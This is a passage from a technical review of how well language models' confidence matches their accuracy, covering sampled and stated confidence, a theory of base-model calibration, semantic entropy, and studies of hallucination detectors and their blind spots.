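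| ECE on SciQ | Sampled (ten answers) | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Claude 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

These large gains in calibration did not make the confidences more useful for identifying errors. Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is higher when the most confident answers are the most accurate. On SciQ, when the models stated four guesses, this area rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for one GPT model and stayed at 0.82 for the other. It fell for the other three models, with the largest drop for Claude 1, from 0.79 to 0.67. For those three models, a developer who wants the model to abstain on doubtful questions would have done better with the sampled confidence.

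### From fifty answers to one confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues returned to base models and free text, where the many wordings of one answer had made token probabilities hard to use. They use sampled confidence with 50 answers per question, and sort the answers into classes of meaning with what they call a collapsing function. The largest class gives both the answer and the confidence. (Measures based on the entropy over such classes, which summarize the whole spread instead of the largest share, come up later.)

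One example question in their prompts is how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The correct answer is 624. Suppose a model writes "624" in 18 of the 50 samples, "James writes 624 pages per year" in 12 and "He writes 624 pages a year" in 5. Another 9 samples leave out one friend and give 312, and the other 6 also leave out the second letter each week and give 156. The class "624" then has 35 samples, so the model's answer is 624 and its confidence is 0.70, although the most common single wording has a share of only 0.36.

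The sorting first reduces each response to a short answer, then groups the answers that agree. For mathematics, a program usually extracts the final number. For full sentences, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracts the short answer. On trivia and other factual questions, the same model also checks whether two short answers agree, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" fall into one class.

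The answer to each question counts as right if the largest class matches the reference answer. Accuracy therefore measures how often a vote over 50 samples is right, not how often a single response is. This distinction matters when answers include reasoning.

Fifty samples are enough for a usable estimate. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.06. If a model guesses a birthday at random, the most common date would usually appear twice in fifty samples, giving a confidence of 0.04. This is far below the one third estimated from three samples.

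### Why ordinary training could produce calibration

A base model learns by lowering its loss, which is the sum of the log scores of each next token in the text. This loss doesn't explicitly include classes of meaning, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if the model were miscalibrated on those classes, there would still be an easy way to lower the loss.

Suppose the largest class is right only 60% of the time when its share is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of every text in that class by 0.64, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, lowers the class's share to 0.6 without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings inside it. This reduces the loss on such questions by about 0.02 on average, the difference between the log scores for reporting 0.7 and 0.6 when the class is right 60% of the time. If training has already made every improvement as simple as this one,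 the miscalibration cannot remain.

The link between calibration and such changes is a theorem. Let $c$ be the share of the largest class for a question, and let $y$ be 1 if the reference answer belongs to that class and 0 if not. A rule $\tau$ assigns an adjustment to each level of confidence, and the changed model multiplies the probability of every text in the largest class by $e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}$ before rescaling. The expected loss then changes by

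$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\left[\ln\left(1-c+c\,e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}\right)-\varepsilon\,\tau(c)\,y\right]$$

and the slope at $\varepsilon=0$ is

$$\Delta'(0)=\mathbb E\left[\tau(c)\,(c-y)\right]$$

If accuracy differs from confidence at some level, a rule that acts only at that level gives a nonzero slope, so a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If accuracy equals confidence at every level, the slope is zero for every rule, and because $\Delta$ is convex, no step of any size lowers the loss. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated on these classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model is close to calibrated when such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly.

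A language model can't adjust whole answers directly, because it writes one token at a time. A second theorem gives the adjustment for each token. Let $g_i$ be the chance that the answer will end up in the largest class once it contains the candidate token $z_i$. The new probability of that token is

$$\tilde p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\;\propto\;p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\left[1+\left(e^{\tau(c)}-1\right)g_i\right]$$

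where $z_{<i}$ is the text so far. In the letters example, an answer that opens with "624" is certain to end in the class 624, so the model would multiply the probability of that opening by 0.64. It would leave "312" alone. If answers that open with "James" end in 624 70% of the time, the factor for "James" is 0.75. All of this is simple arithmetic for a model that can already compute $c$ and $g_i$. It need not be able to find the right answer, only to foresee where its own answer is heading.

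### What remains conjecture

The proofs do not show that real base models are calibrated. That conclusion requires two further steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial support for each.

One step is that training finds every easy improvement, which the study assumes. Earlier theory gives some support by showing that training a slightly larger network to the lowest possible loss removes the improvements that a small network could represent, but actual pretraining is not guaranteed to reach that minimum. The other step is that an adjustment that is simple to write down is also simple to learn. The second theorem shows only that a small circuit could carry out the adjustment, given $c$ and $g_i$.

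Strictly, the theory applies to the text on which the model was trained, which includes much more than trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that this text is broad enough to include material much like each test. They expect an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because a model that learned from text containing those misconceptions may repeat them with confidence.

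The practical form of the conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. Researchers can check this condition without knowing the right answers. It should hold for a question such as the capital of France and fail for a problem that takes a page of working to solve.

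### Over 650 experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and Microsoft's phi-4, mostly between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer. They used chain of thought only for the two mathematics sets. They measured calibration error using smooth ECE with the width fixed at 0.05.

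| Model and style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

On OpenMathInstruct-2, the 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter base versions of Qwen3 had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.03 when they answered in phrases or sentences. In every other configuration of these models, the error was between 0.10 and 0.95. An error of 0.95 means that a model gives the same answer almost every time and is almost always wrong. The largest values are somewhat suspect because they could come from a failure to extract the answers properly as well as from overconfidence.

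Among base models that answered briefly, calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, and models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities that models assigned to lettered options. A small model can be calibrated on sampled answers if those answers vary widely on the many questions it can't answer.

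The result for base models is the strongest evidence in the study because it could have contradicted the theory. The other two predictions are weaker because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training or with a chain of thought but does not rule it out, so neither outcome could have refuted the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work had reported versions of all these patterns.

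To test the mechanism more directly, Apple's researchers trained LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed model) for five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to predict the model's own final answers on GSM8K from the question alone, even when the model would have used a chain of thought to reach them. The researchers then measured the gap between the adapter's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. The five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases, and those with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the conjecture requires.

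The correlation rests largely on the contrast between chains of thought and other answers, since the only other case with a large gap was the smallest model answering in sentences. If chains of thought were miscalibrated for some other reason, the correlation would look much the same. The small model is stronger evidence because it lost both its calibration and its ability to foresee its answers even though it wasn't reasoning first, but it is a single case in one family of models on one set of questions.

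### Which kinds of post-training do the damage

The theory depends on the log score, so its predictions differ by type of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers with the same loss as pretraining, so it should leave calibration largely intact. Training on rewards or preferences uses a different objective, so this prediction does not apply to it.

A small example shows why that matters. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but on questions of that type the first is right 60% of the time. The log score is best when the model gives the first answer with probability 0.6. If training instead pays a reward of 1 for each right answer, and the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

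$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model then gives the first answer every time, and its sampled confidence is 1 while its accuracy is 0.6. Tian and colleagues had described the same pressure in RLHF, which favours putting all the probability on the preferred answer over matching how often each answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports strong overconfidence in a version of Llama-3.1-8B after DPO. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that also accept images,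 found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more question sets than it harmed. This still fits the theory, because the fine-tuning of the LLaVA models in that study was supervised.

The base model often remains available after post-training and can be used to correct the post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without labeled answers. For a Llama-3.1-8B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the method lowered the ECE on medical exam questions from 0.25 to 0.05. The base model can also come from another developer. Using Google's small Gemma-3-12B base model as the reference lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.21 to 0.07. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes another correction that leaves the model's weights unchanged.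 These methods adjust confidence after training, while others change the training reward to encourage the model to report its true chance of being right.

### Reasoning and the two kinds of confidence

With a chain of thought, base models are underconfident in their most common answer, but their confidence can still match their accuracy on a single attempt. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority. Suppose that on every question 35 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers. The confidence is 0.7 but the most common answer is always right, so the calibration error is 0.3. Someone who runs the model once, however, has a 70% chance of getting the right answer, which matches the confidence.

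That explanation does not account for the overconfidence of post-trained models on competition mathematics. On these problems, the most common answer is wrong more often than its share of the sampled answers implies, so agreement between reasoning chains overstates how likely the answer is to be correct.

Work on stated confidence seems to point the other way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering state better calibrated confidences than ordinary models, and that their calibration improves as they reason. Qwen3, which can run with or without this reasoning, was significantly better calibrated with it. To test whether the benefit came from the training or the reasoning, the researchers put three samples of another model's long reasoning into the prompts of ordinary models. Calibration improved on both sets of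 questions and on all three measures.

Both results can hold because sampled and stated confidence draw on different information. All runs of a question share one sampled confidence, but each run can state its own. In the example with 35 right chains out of 50, the sampled confidence is 0.7. Suppose the model states 95% in 36 runs, of which 34 are right, and 5% in the other 14, of which one is right. Its stated confidences are well calibrated for single runs, and 13 of the 15 errors are in the runs where it states 5%. A model that states its confidence after reasoning can take account of a failed check or a step that didn't follow. That information isn't available at the start of the answer, which is where the theory of calibrated base models requires the distribution to be predictable.

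Training also affects sampled and stated confidence differently. The log score pushes the shares of a base model's sampled answers towards their true frequencies. It puts no comparable pressure on a written "80%", because such numbers in the training text mostly describe how sure a human writer was, not how often the model is right. Preference training can then push the sampled shares towards 1 without moving the stated number by the same amount. This would explain why Tian and colleagues, who tested only post-trained models, found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't study stated confidence, so their results don't settle whether its calibration can emerge from training in a similar way. Experiments on Gemma 3 address the separate question of how a model arrives at the number it writes.

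It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason step by step and then state its confidence in a separate turn. The ECE on TriviaQA was 0.11, against 0.13 without the reasoning, but after temperature scaling the version with reasoning was slightly worse. Asking for two guesses in the same two-turn format lowered the ECE to 0.05. The reasoning prompt led to a single answer, so considering alternatives may matter more than the length of the reasoning. Better answers may also explain part of the gain, as they did for the reasoning models that Amit and colleagues tested on SALT.

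## Semantic entropy, and what later tests show that hallucination detectors detect

Sampled confidence depends only on the share of the most common answer, while semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining answers divide. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to build a detector that needs no training or labeled answers. The detector flags a question when a model's answers differ too much in meaning. Like sampled confidence, it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Much of the later research is about how common such errors are and whether other signals can catch them.

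### From ten answers to a label

The detector first samples answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten per question at a temperature of 1 and used them only to measure how much the answers varied. (Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.) They drew one more at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most likely tokens, and marked that answer right or wrong.

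The second step groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "3 July 1950" entails "July 1950", but "July 1950" does not entail "3 July 1950". The comparison takes the question into account, so a one-word answer can match a full sentence. GPT-3.5 judged the entailments. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. Ten answers need 18 judgements if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ, in addition to the computation needed to generate the extra samples.

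The third step computes the entropy of the groups. If group $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and six answers mean Sydney, three mean Canberra and one means Melbourne. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10$ or 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all mean Sydney give 0.

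The last step applies a threshold. At 0.5 nats, for example, the detector flags the question when the ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, but not when all ten are Sydney, even though Sydney is wrong.

This version uses only counts, so it works on any model that returns text. The standard version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group (averaged over tokens, so that long answers aren't penalized) and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

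Semantic entropy and sampled confidence can rank questions differently. Ten sampled answers that split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 by meaning have the same top share as ten that split 6, 3 and 1, but their entropy is 1.23 instead of 0.90. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of only 0.69, so it ranks as safer than the 6, 3 and 1 split even though its top share is lower. Entropy can rank questions by risk, but it is not a probability, so a developer who wants a calibrated confidence has to convert it using marked answers.

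The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

### The results in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld any supplied passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

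Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 pairings of model and question set, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy over exact wordings, without the grouping, averaged 0.691, Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) averaged 0.698, and a probe on the hidden activations averaged 0.687. The probe did worse still when its training and test questions came from different sets, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training questions. These results were strong for models of the time, but all six are now several generations old.

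For longer text, the researchers asked GPT-4 for biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the detector computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. The questions are needed because a regenerated sentence may turn to another subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession, and this would look like disagreement. The method beat both P(True) and a plain request to check the claim, although P(True) did slightly better once the system discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

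Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random seed could have changed them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). They excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training text, and systematic failures of reasoning.

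Their scoring, however, counted every wrong answer as an error to catch, so they read 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also argued that arbitrary errors must make up much of the total, since semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle learn to spot the other kinds. That doesn't strictly follow, because the probe was trained on 400 examples and may have lost for lack of data. The result shows that many errors in these models came with disagreement among the sampled answers, but it doesn't establish how many came without it.

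### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for the opposite kind of error, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. Each question had to pass three checks.

Simhi and colleagues first checked whether the model knew the answer. After three solved examples, it had to answer correctly six times out of six, once by always picking the most likely token and five times by sampling. They then put a new opening before the question and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. In one opening, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, take a hard test on which guessing earns partial credit. Alice is smarter, and Bob gives the answers. Finally, the researchers checked whether the model was certain,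 using three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers passed the threshold for certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The tests covered Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Certainty in wrong answers was at least as high for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as for the 9-billion one. Post-training increased this certainty, just as it worsened calibration in the studies of GPT-4 and Mistral. About 20% of the base Mistral-7B model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had one above 0.9.

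Any imperfect measure of certainty will place some errors above its best threshold, so the rates alone don't show that high-certainty errors are a distinct kind. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced these errors under both openings. When they measured certainty by token probability for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either opening did so under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 4%. With semantic entropy, the figures were 17% and 3%. Something about the questions therefore contributes to high-certainty errors, though most of these errors appeared under only one opening.

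The 10% to 40% figure applies to questions that the model had already answered correctly six times, and to openings that the researchers chose because they lead models into mistakes, so it doesn't measure the share of certain errors in ordinary use. The story of Alice and Bob may also lead the model to imitate a weaker student, which would partly explain the wrong answers. The experiment does establish that a model can answer wrongly even when its entropy is low and it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, calls this failure "certainty misalignment" and points out that earlier reports of certain errors may have mixed it with cases where the model lacked the fact.

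### Why a good AUROC does not secure a low error rate

A hospital might want a model to abstain from enough questions that at most 5% of the answers it does give are wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether semantic entropy can be used to keep errors within such a limit. They compared it with a probe on the hidden activations at the question, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better for some models and the probe did better for others.

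| AUROC on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The two signals were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54), so each carried information that the other lacked. With Qwen, for example, a large share of questions had an entropy at or near zero. These included both right and wrong answers, which no entropy threshold could separate. The probe gave the same questions a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

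A made-up case shows how this can put a target out of reach even when the AUROC seems to support it. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Of the right answers, 650 have zero entropy and 50 have an entropy of 1. Of the 300 wrong answers, 75 have zero entropy and 225 have an entropy of 1. The AUROC is 0.84, about the same as Qwen's. But the strictest possible threshold still accepts all 725 answers with zero entropy, and 75 of them are wrong, an error rate of 10.3%. The hospital can't reach 5% unless the model answers nothing. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, most of which entropy ranks correctly, but a strict target depends only on the answers with the lowest entropy.

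A second signal can help by dividing the answers that have zero entropy. If a probe picked out 400 of the 650 right answers in that group and only 10 of the 75 wrong ones, the system could answer those 410 questions with an error rate of 2.4%.

Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions from BioASQ, the methods based on entropy could not bring the error rate below 15% while still answering a useful share of the questions. To measure the consequence, the researchers set a threshold for each target error rate on one batch of questions and checked the rate it produced on another. They call the average gap, over targets from 5% to 30%, the target calibration error:

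$$\mathrm{TCE}=\mathbb E_{\alpha}\bigl[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the actual error rate among the answers given. The actual rate stayed well above the strict targets for entropy alone on BioASQ.

The remedy was a small logistic regression that combines the entropy and the probe's score into a single risk score. Across the four models and three question sets, the combination raised the AUROC over entropy alone. In most cases it also lowered the target calibration error and improved the trade-off between the error rate and the share of questions answered. On MedicalQA, the hardest set, adding the probe didn't reliably improve the target calibration error. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

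The gains depend on a probe that needs marked answers for training, a requirement semantic entropy was designed to avoid. They may also be slightly overstated, because the combination and the probe were trained on the same questions. The tests used only short answers and small models, so the floor might be higher or lower for a large model.

### Detectors compared in 2026

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using stronger models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models). On three sets of open questions, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.761, the second lowest of eleven methods that measure disagreement between samples. The best of the eleven reached only 0.783, so the choice among them made little difference.

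One method based on stated confidence asks the model to list several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", and to give each a probability so that the total is 1. In a single run this had a mean AUROC of 0.771, slightly better than semantic entropy from five samples. Averaging over repeated runs raised it to 0.825. On TriviaQA with GPT-5-mini, the method scored 0.863 and semantic entropy scored 0.708. Wang and Zhang also found that methods combining stated confidence with agreement between samples did well under most conditions, though no method was best in every case.

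The comparison somewhat disadvantages semantic entropy. It used five samples, which allow fewer distinct levels of entropy than the ten that Farquhar and colleagues used, and it grouped them with a smaller entailment model. The averaged stated confidences also came with their own choice of answer, so the methods did not all score exactly the same answers. But accuracy differed by only about one percentage point, which is unlikely to explain a six-point gap in AUROC.

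Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested more methods on more kinds of error, but used older models. They ran 46 estimators on Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. The models were asked for short facts in one task and long articles in another. In a third, they were asked about things that don't exist, where the right response is to reject the question. In the fourth, RAGTruth, they were given documents, and any statement the documents did not support counted as a hallucination, even if it was true.

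Most estimators did moderately or very well on short facts but not much better than chance on RAGTruth. The ranking of the methods hardly carried over from one task to another. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 to 0.13 on average between tasks for the same model. It was 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. A developer therefore has little reason to expect the best detector for trivia to be the best for summaries.

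Answer length again did surprisingly well as a detector. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 estimators reached 0.69. People had marked these answers, so the marking error that Santilli and colleagues found does not explain this result. Longer answers contain more statements, so at least one is more likely to lack support. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, the token count was almost no help in identifying those with hallucinations.

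Agnimo and colleagues used these three models because RAGTruth has human annotations of their answers and because they could read the models' token probabilities. Their numbers may not hold for current models, but Wang and Zhang also found, using newer models, that the best method changes with the setting.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

All these comparisons put every wrong answer in one class. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that this grouping hides what detectors detect. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, which they divide by whether the model answers correctly when asked in a different way.

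To see how other researchers use the word, they classified 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source, and 4% as inconsistency within a response. Only 23% of the papers used one of the first two definitions and also distinguished hallucination from uncertainty.

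Kim and colleagues say that the other 77% treat hallucination and uncertainty alike or use one as a stand-in for the other. The classification in their appendix is less stark. Eleven papers use uncertainty as a stand-in, and 55 treat all wrong outputs the same way, which need not involve measuring uncertainty. The remaining 25 draw the distinction, but the 23% excludes four of these because they define hallucination by a source or by inconsistency.

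They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new categories. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen said that it was important to classify errors by whether the model lacks a fact or has it but misapplies it. A survey of 24 volunteers can't measure opinion across the field, but the gap between what they recommended and what they had done matches the audit.

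The classification works by repetition. Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with three different instructions (such as "output only the answer") and five sampling settings, or 450 combinations in all. None of the paraphrases was supposed to add a hint. If the model got the original question wrong, the question received one of three labels:

- *Recoverable error*: at least one combination produces the right answer.
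- *Expressed uncertainty*: no combination produces the right answer, and in at least one the model says that it doesn't know.
- *Persistent error*: no combination produces either the right answer or an admission of doubt.

Kim and colleagues call a recoverable error a semantic illusion, after a question used in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer two, although they know that it was Noah. Kim and colleagues call a persistent error a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for an error that another sample might have avoided. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore call the sotorasib answer, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion. The names "recoverable" and "persistent" avoid this confusion.

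The new labels also don't correspond to high and low entropy, because an error counts as persistent if the model is wrong every time, even if its wrong answers differ.

| Behaviour of the model | Semantic entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right in some samples, wrong in others | Above 0 | Recoverable |
| A different wrong birthday each time | High | Persistent |
| The same wrong answer in every wording | 0 | Persistent |
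| Always wrong in one wording, right in another | 0 for the first wording | Recoverable |

Simhi and colleagues studied the case in the last row. Semantic entropy would catch the errors in the first two rows and miss those in the last two, so it should catch some errors with each label.

### What the detectors missed

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Seven use some measure of uncertainty, though none uses semantic entropy. The most similar method is SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether further samples support an answer. The methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

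The researchers labeled the questions twice, first using the three plain instructions and then adding a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives averages over the seven detectors based on uncertainty. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
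| Share of errors, plain instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Mean score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Under both schemes, the detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because an answer that admits doubt is not a hallucination by their definition and already warns the reader. A method could therefore look good in a test by flagging answers that need no flag. Under the second scheme, the detectors also missed half of the persistent errors, which readers are least likely to notice.

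The labeling method weakens the first of these conclusions. A question is labeled as expressed uncertainty if the model says "I don't know" in even one of the combinations. The model may still have answered the original question, the only one the detector was given, with a confident error. A high score for that answer would be correct even by the strict definition. Under the second scheme, this probably applies to many of the questions, because most of them moved into the category only after the researchers added the fourth instruction. Under the plain instructions, the category holds just 2% of the errors, so its average is based on few examples.

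The formal definitions also set a strict cutoff for doubt. An answer counts as uncertain only if the model refuses or states a confidence of exactly 0, so a guess with a stated confidence of 10% would count as confident. This may matter little in practice, because the models tended to state near-zero confidence when they declined to answer and high confidence when they gave a wrong answer.

The 50.4% should also be read in context, because the detectors did worst on errors that the models never qualified or corrected, and those errors were rare in this test. Multiplying each miss rate by the share of errors it applies to gives a total miss rate of about 35% under either scheme, as expected if the detectors scored the same answers and only the labels changed. Under the second scheme, persistent errors contribute 2 of those 35 percentage points and recoverable errors contribute 23, so most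 of the errors the detectors missed were ones that a rewording can fix.

The detectors also differed greatly. The standard deviation across the seven was 33.5 percentage points for persistent errors and 24.9 for recoverable ones, both larger than the 14.5-point gap between the two averages. The averages don't show whether every detector has the gap or a few poor ones produce it. But under the plain instructions, these detectors missed persistent errors slightly less often than recoverable ones.

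### Whether a recovered answer shows knowledge

Kim and colleagues treat a right answer under any rewording as a sign that the model could access the knowledge. They checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average, which is evidence against hidden hints but doesn't rule out luck. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt would succeed at least once in 450 independent attempts about 99% of the time. The experiment's attempts are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but one success in so many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge.

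For the typical recoverable error, more than one paraphrase produced the right answer. The median share of paraphrases that did so was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, which is about how often a model would be right if it guessed at random among six or seven plausible names. Simhi and colleagues credited a model with knowledge only if it answered correctly six times out of six, and many of the recoverable errors would fail that test.

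The labels also depend on how many rewordings the evaluator tries. Another attempt can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper bound, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They found that about ten paraphrases give mostly the same labels as all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), and they recommend using ten, with low-temperature sampling or no sampling. Using fewer attempts also makes it less likely that a lucky correct answer will be counted as a recovery. If each attempt had a 1% chance of being right by luck, ten independent attempts would produce a false recovery about 10% of the time.

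The labels predict which errors a method can correct, whether or not they measure what a model knows. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and under 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Part of this difference comes from the definition, because an error that 450 variations failed to correct is likely to remain after similar attempts. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the variations, and that the difference also holds for methods that don't use rewording. This answers the objection that the methods had access to the labels, but the definition of a persistent error still selects hard questions.

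Methods that rely on the model's own expressions of doubt were the worst at detecting persistent errors, as expected, since those answers express none. Methods that read hidden activations or attention did best among those based on uncertainty, and they found persistent errors more often than recoverable ones. The comparison is limited because only four methods read internal signals and two rely on expressed doubt, with one method in both groups. But it agrees with a finding by Phillips and colleagues on different models, that a probe could separate some right and wrong answers that all had an entropy of zero.

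## The proof that calibrated base models make errors, and its counterpart for detectors

Apple's experiments suggest that ordinary training leaves base models calibrated when they answer briefly. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and colleagues have proved that a base model with one kind of calibration, in which its output matches the statistics of its training text, must sometimes state falsehoods, even if that text contains none. A separate proof shows that a detector trained only on true statements usually can't learn to recognize hallucinations. Both proofs use simplified models of language, so how far they apply to a real chatbot depends on how well their assumptions fit it.

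### Facts that follow no pattern

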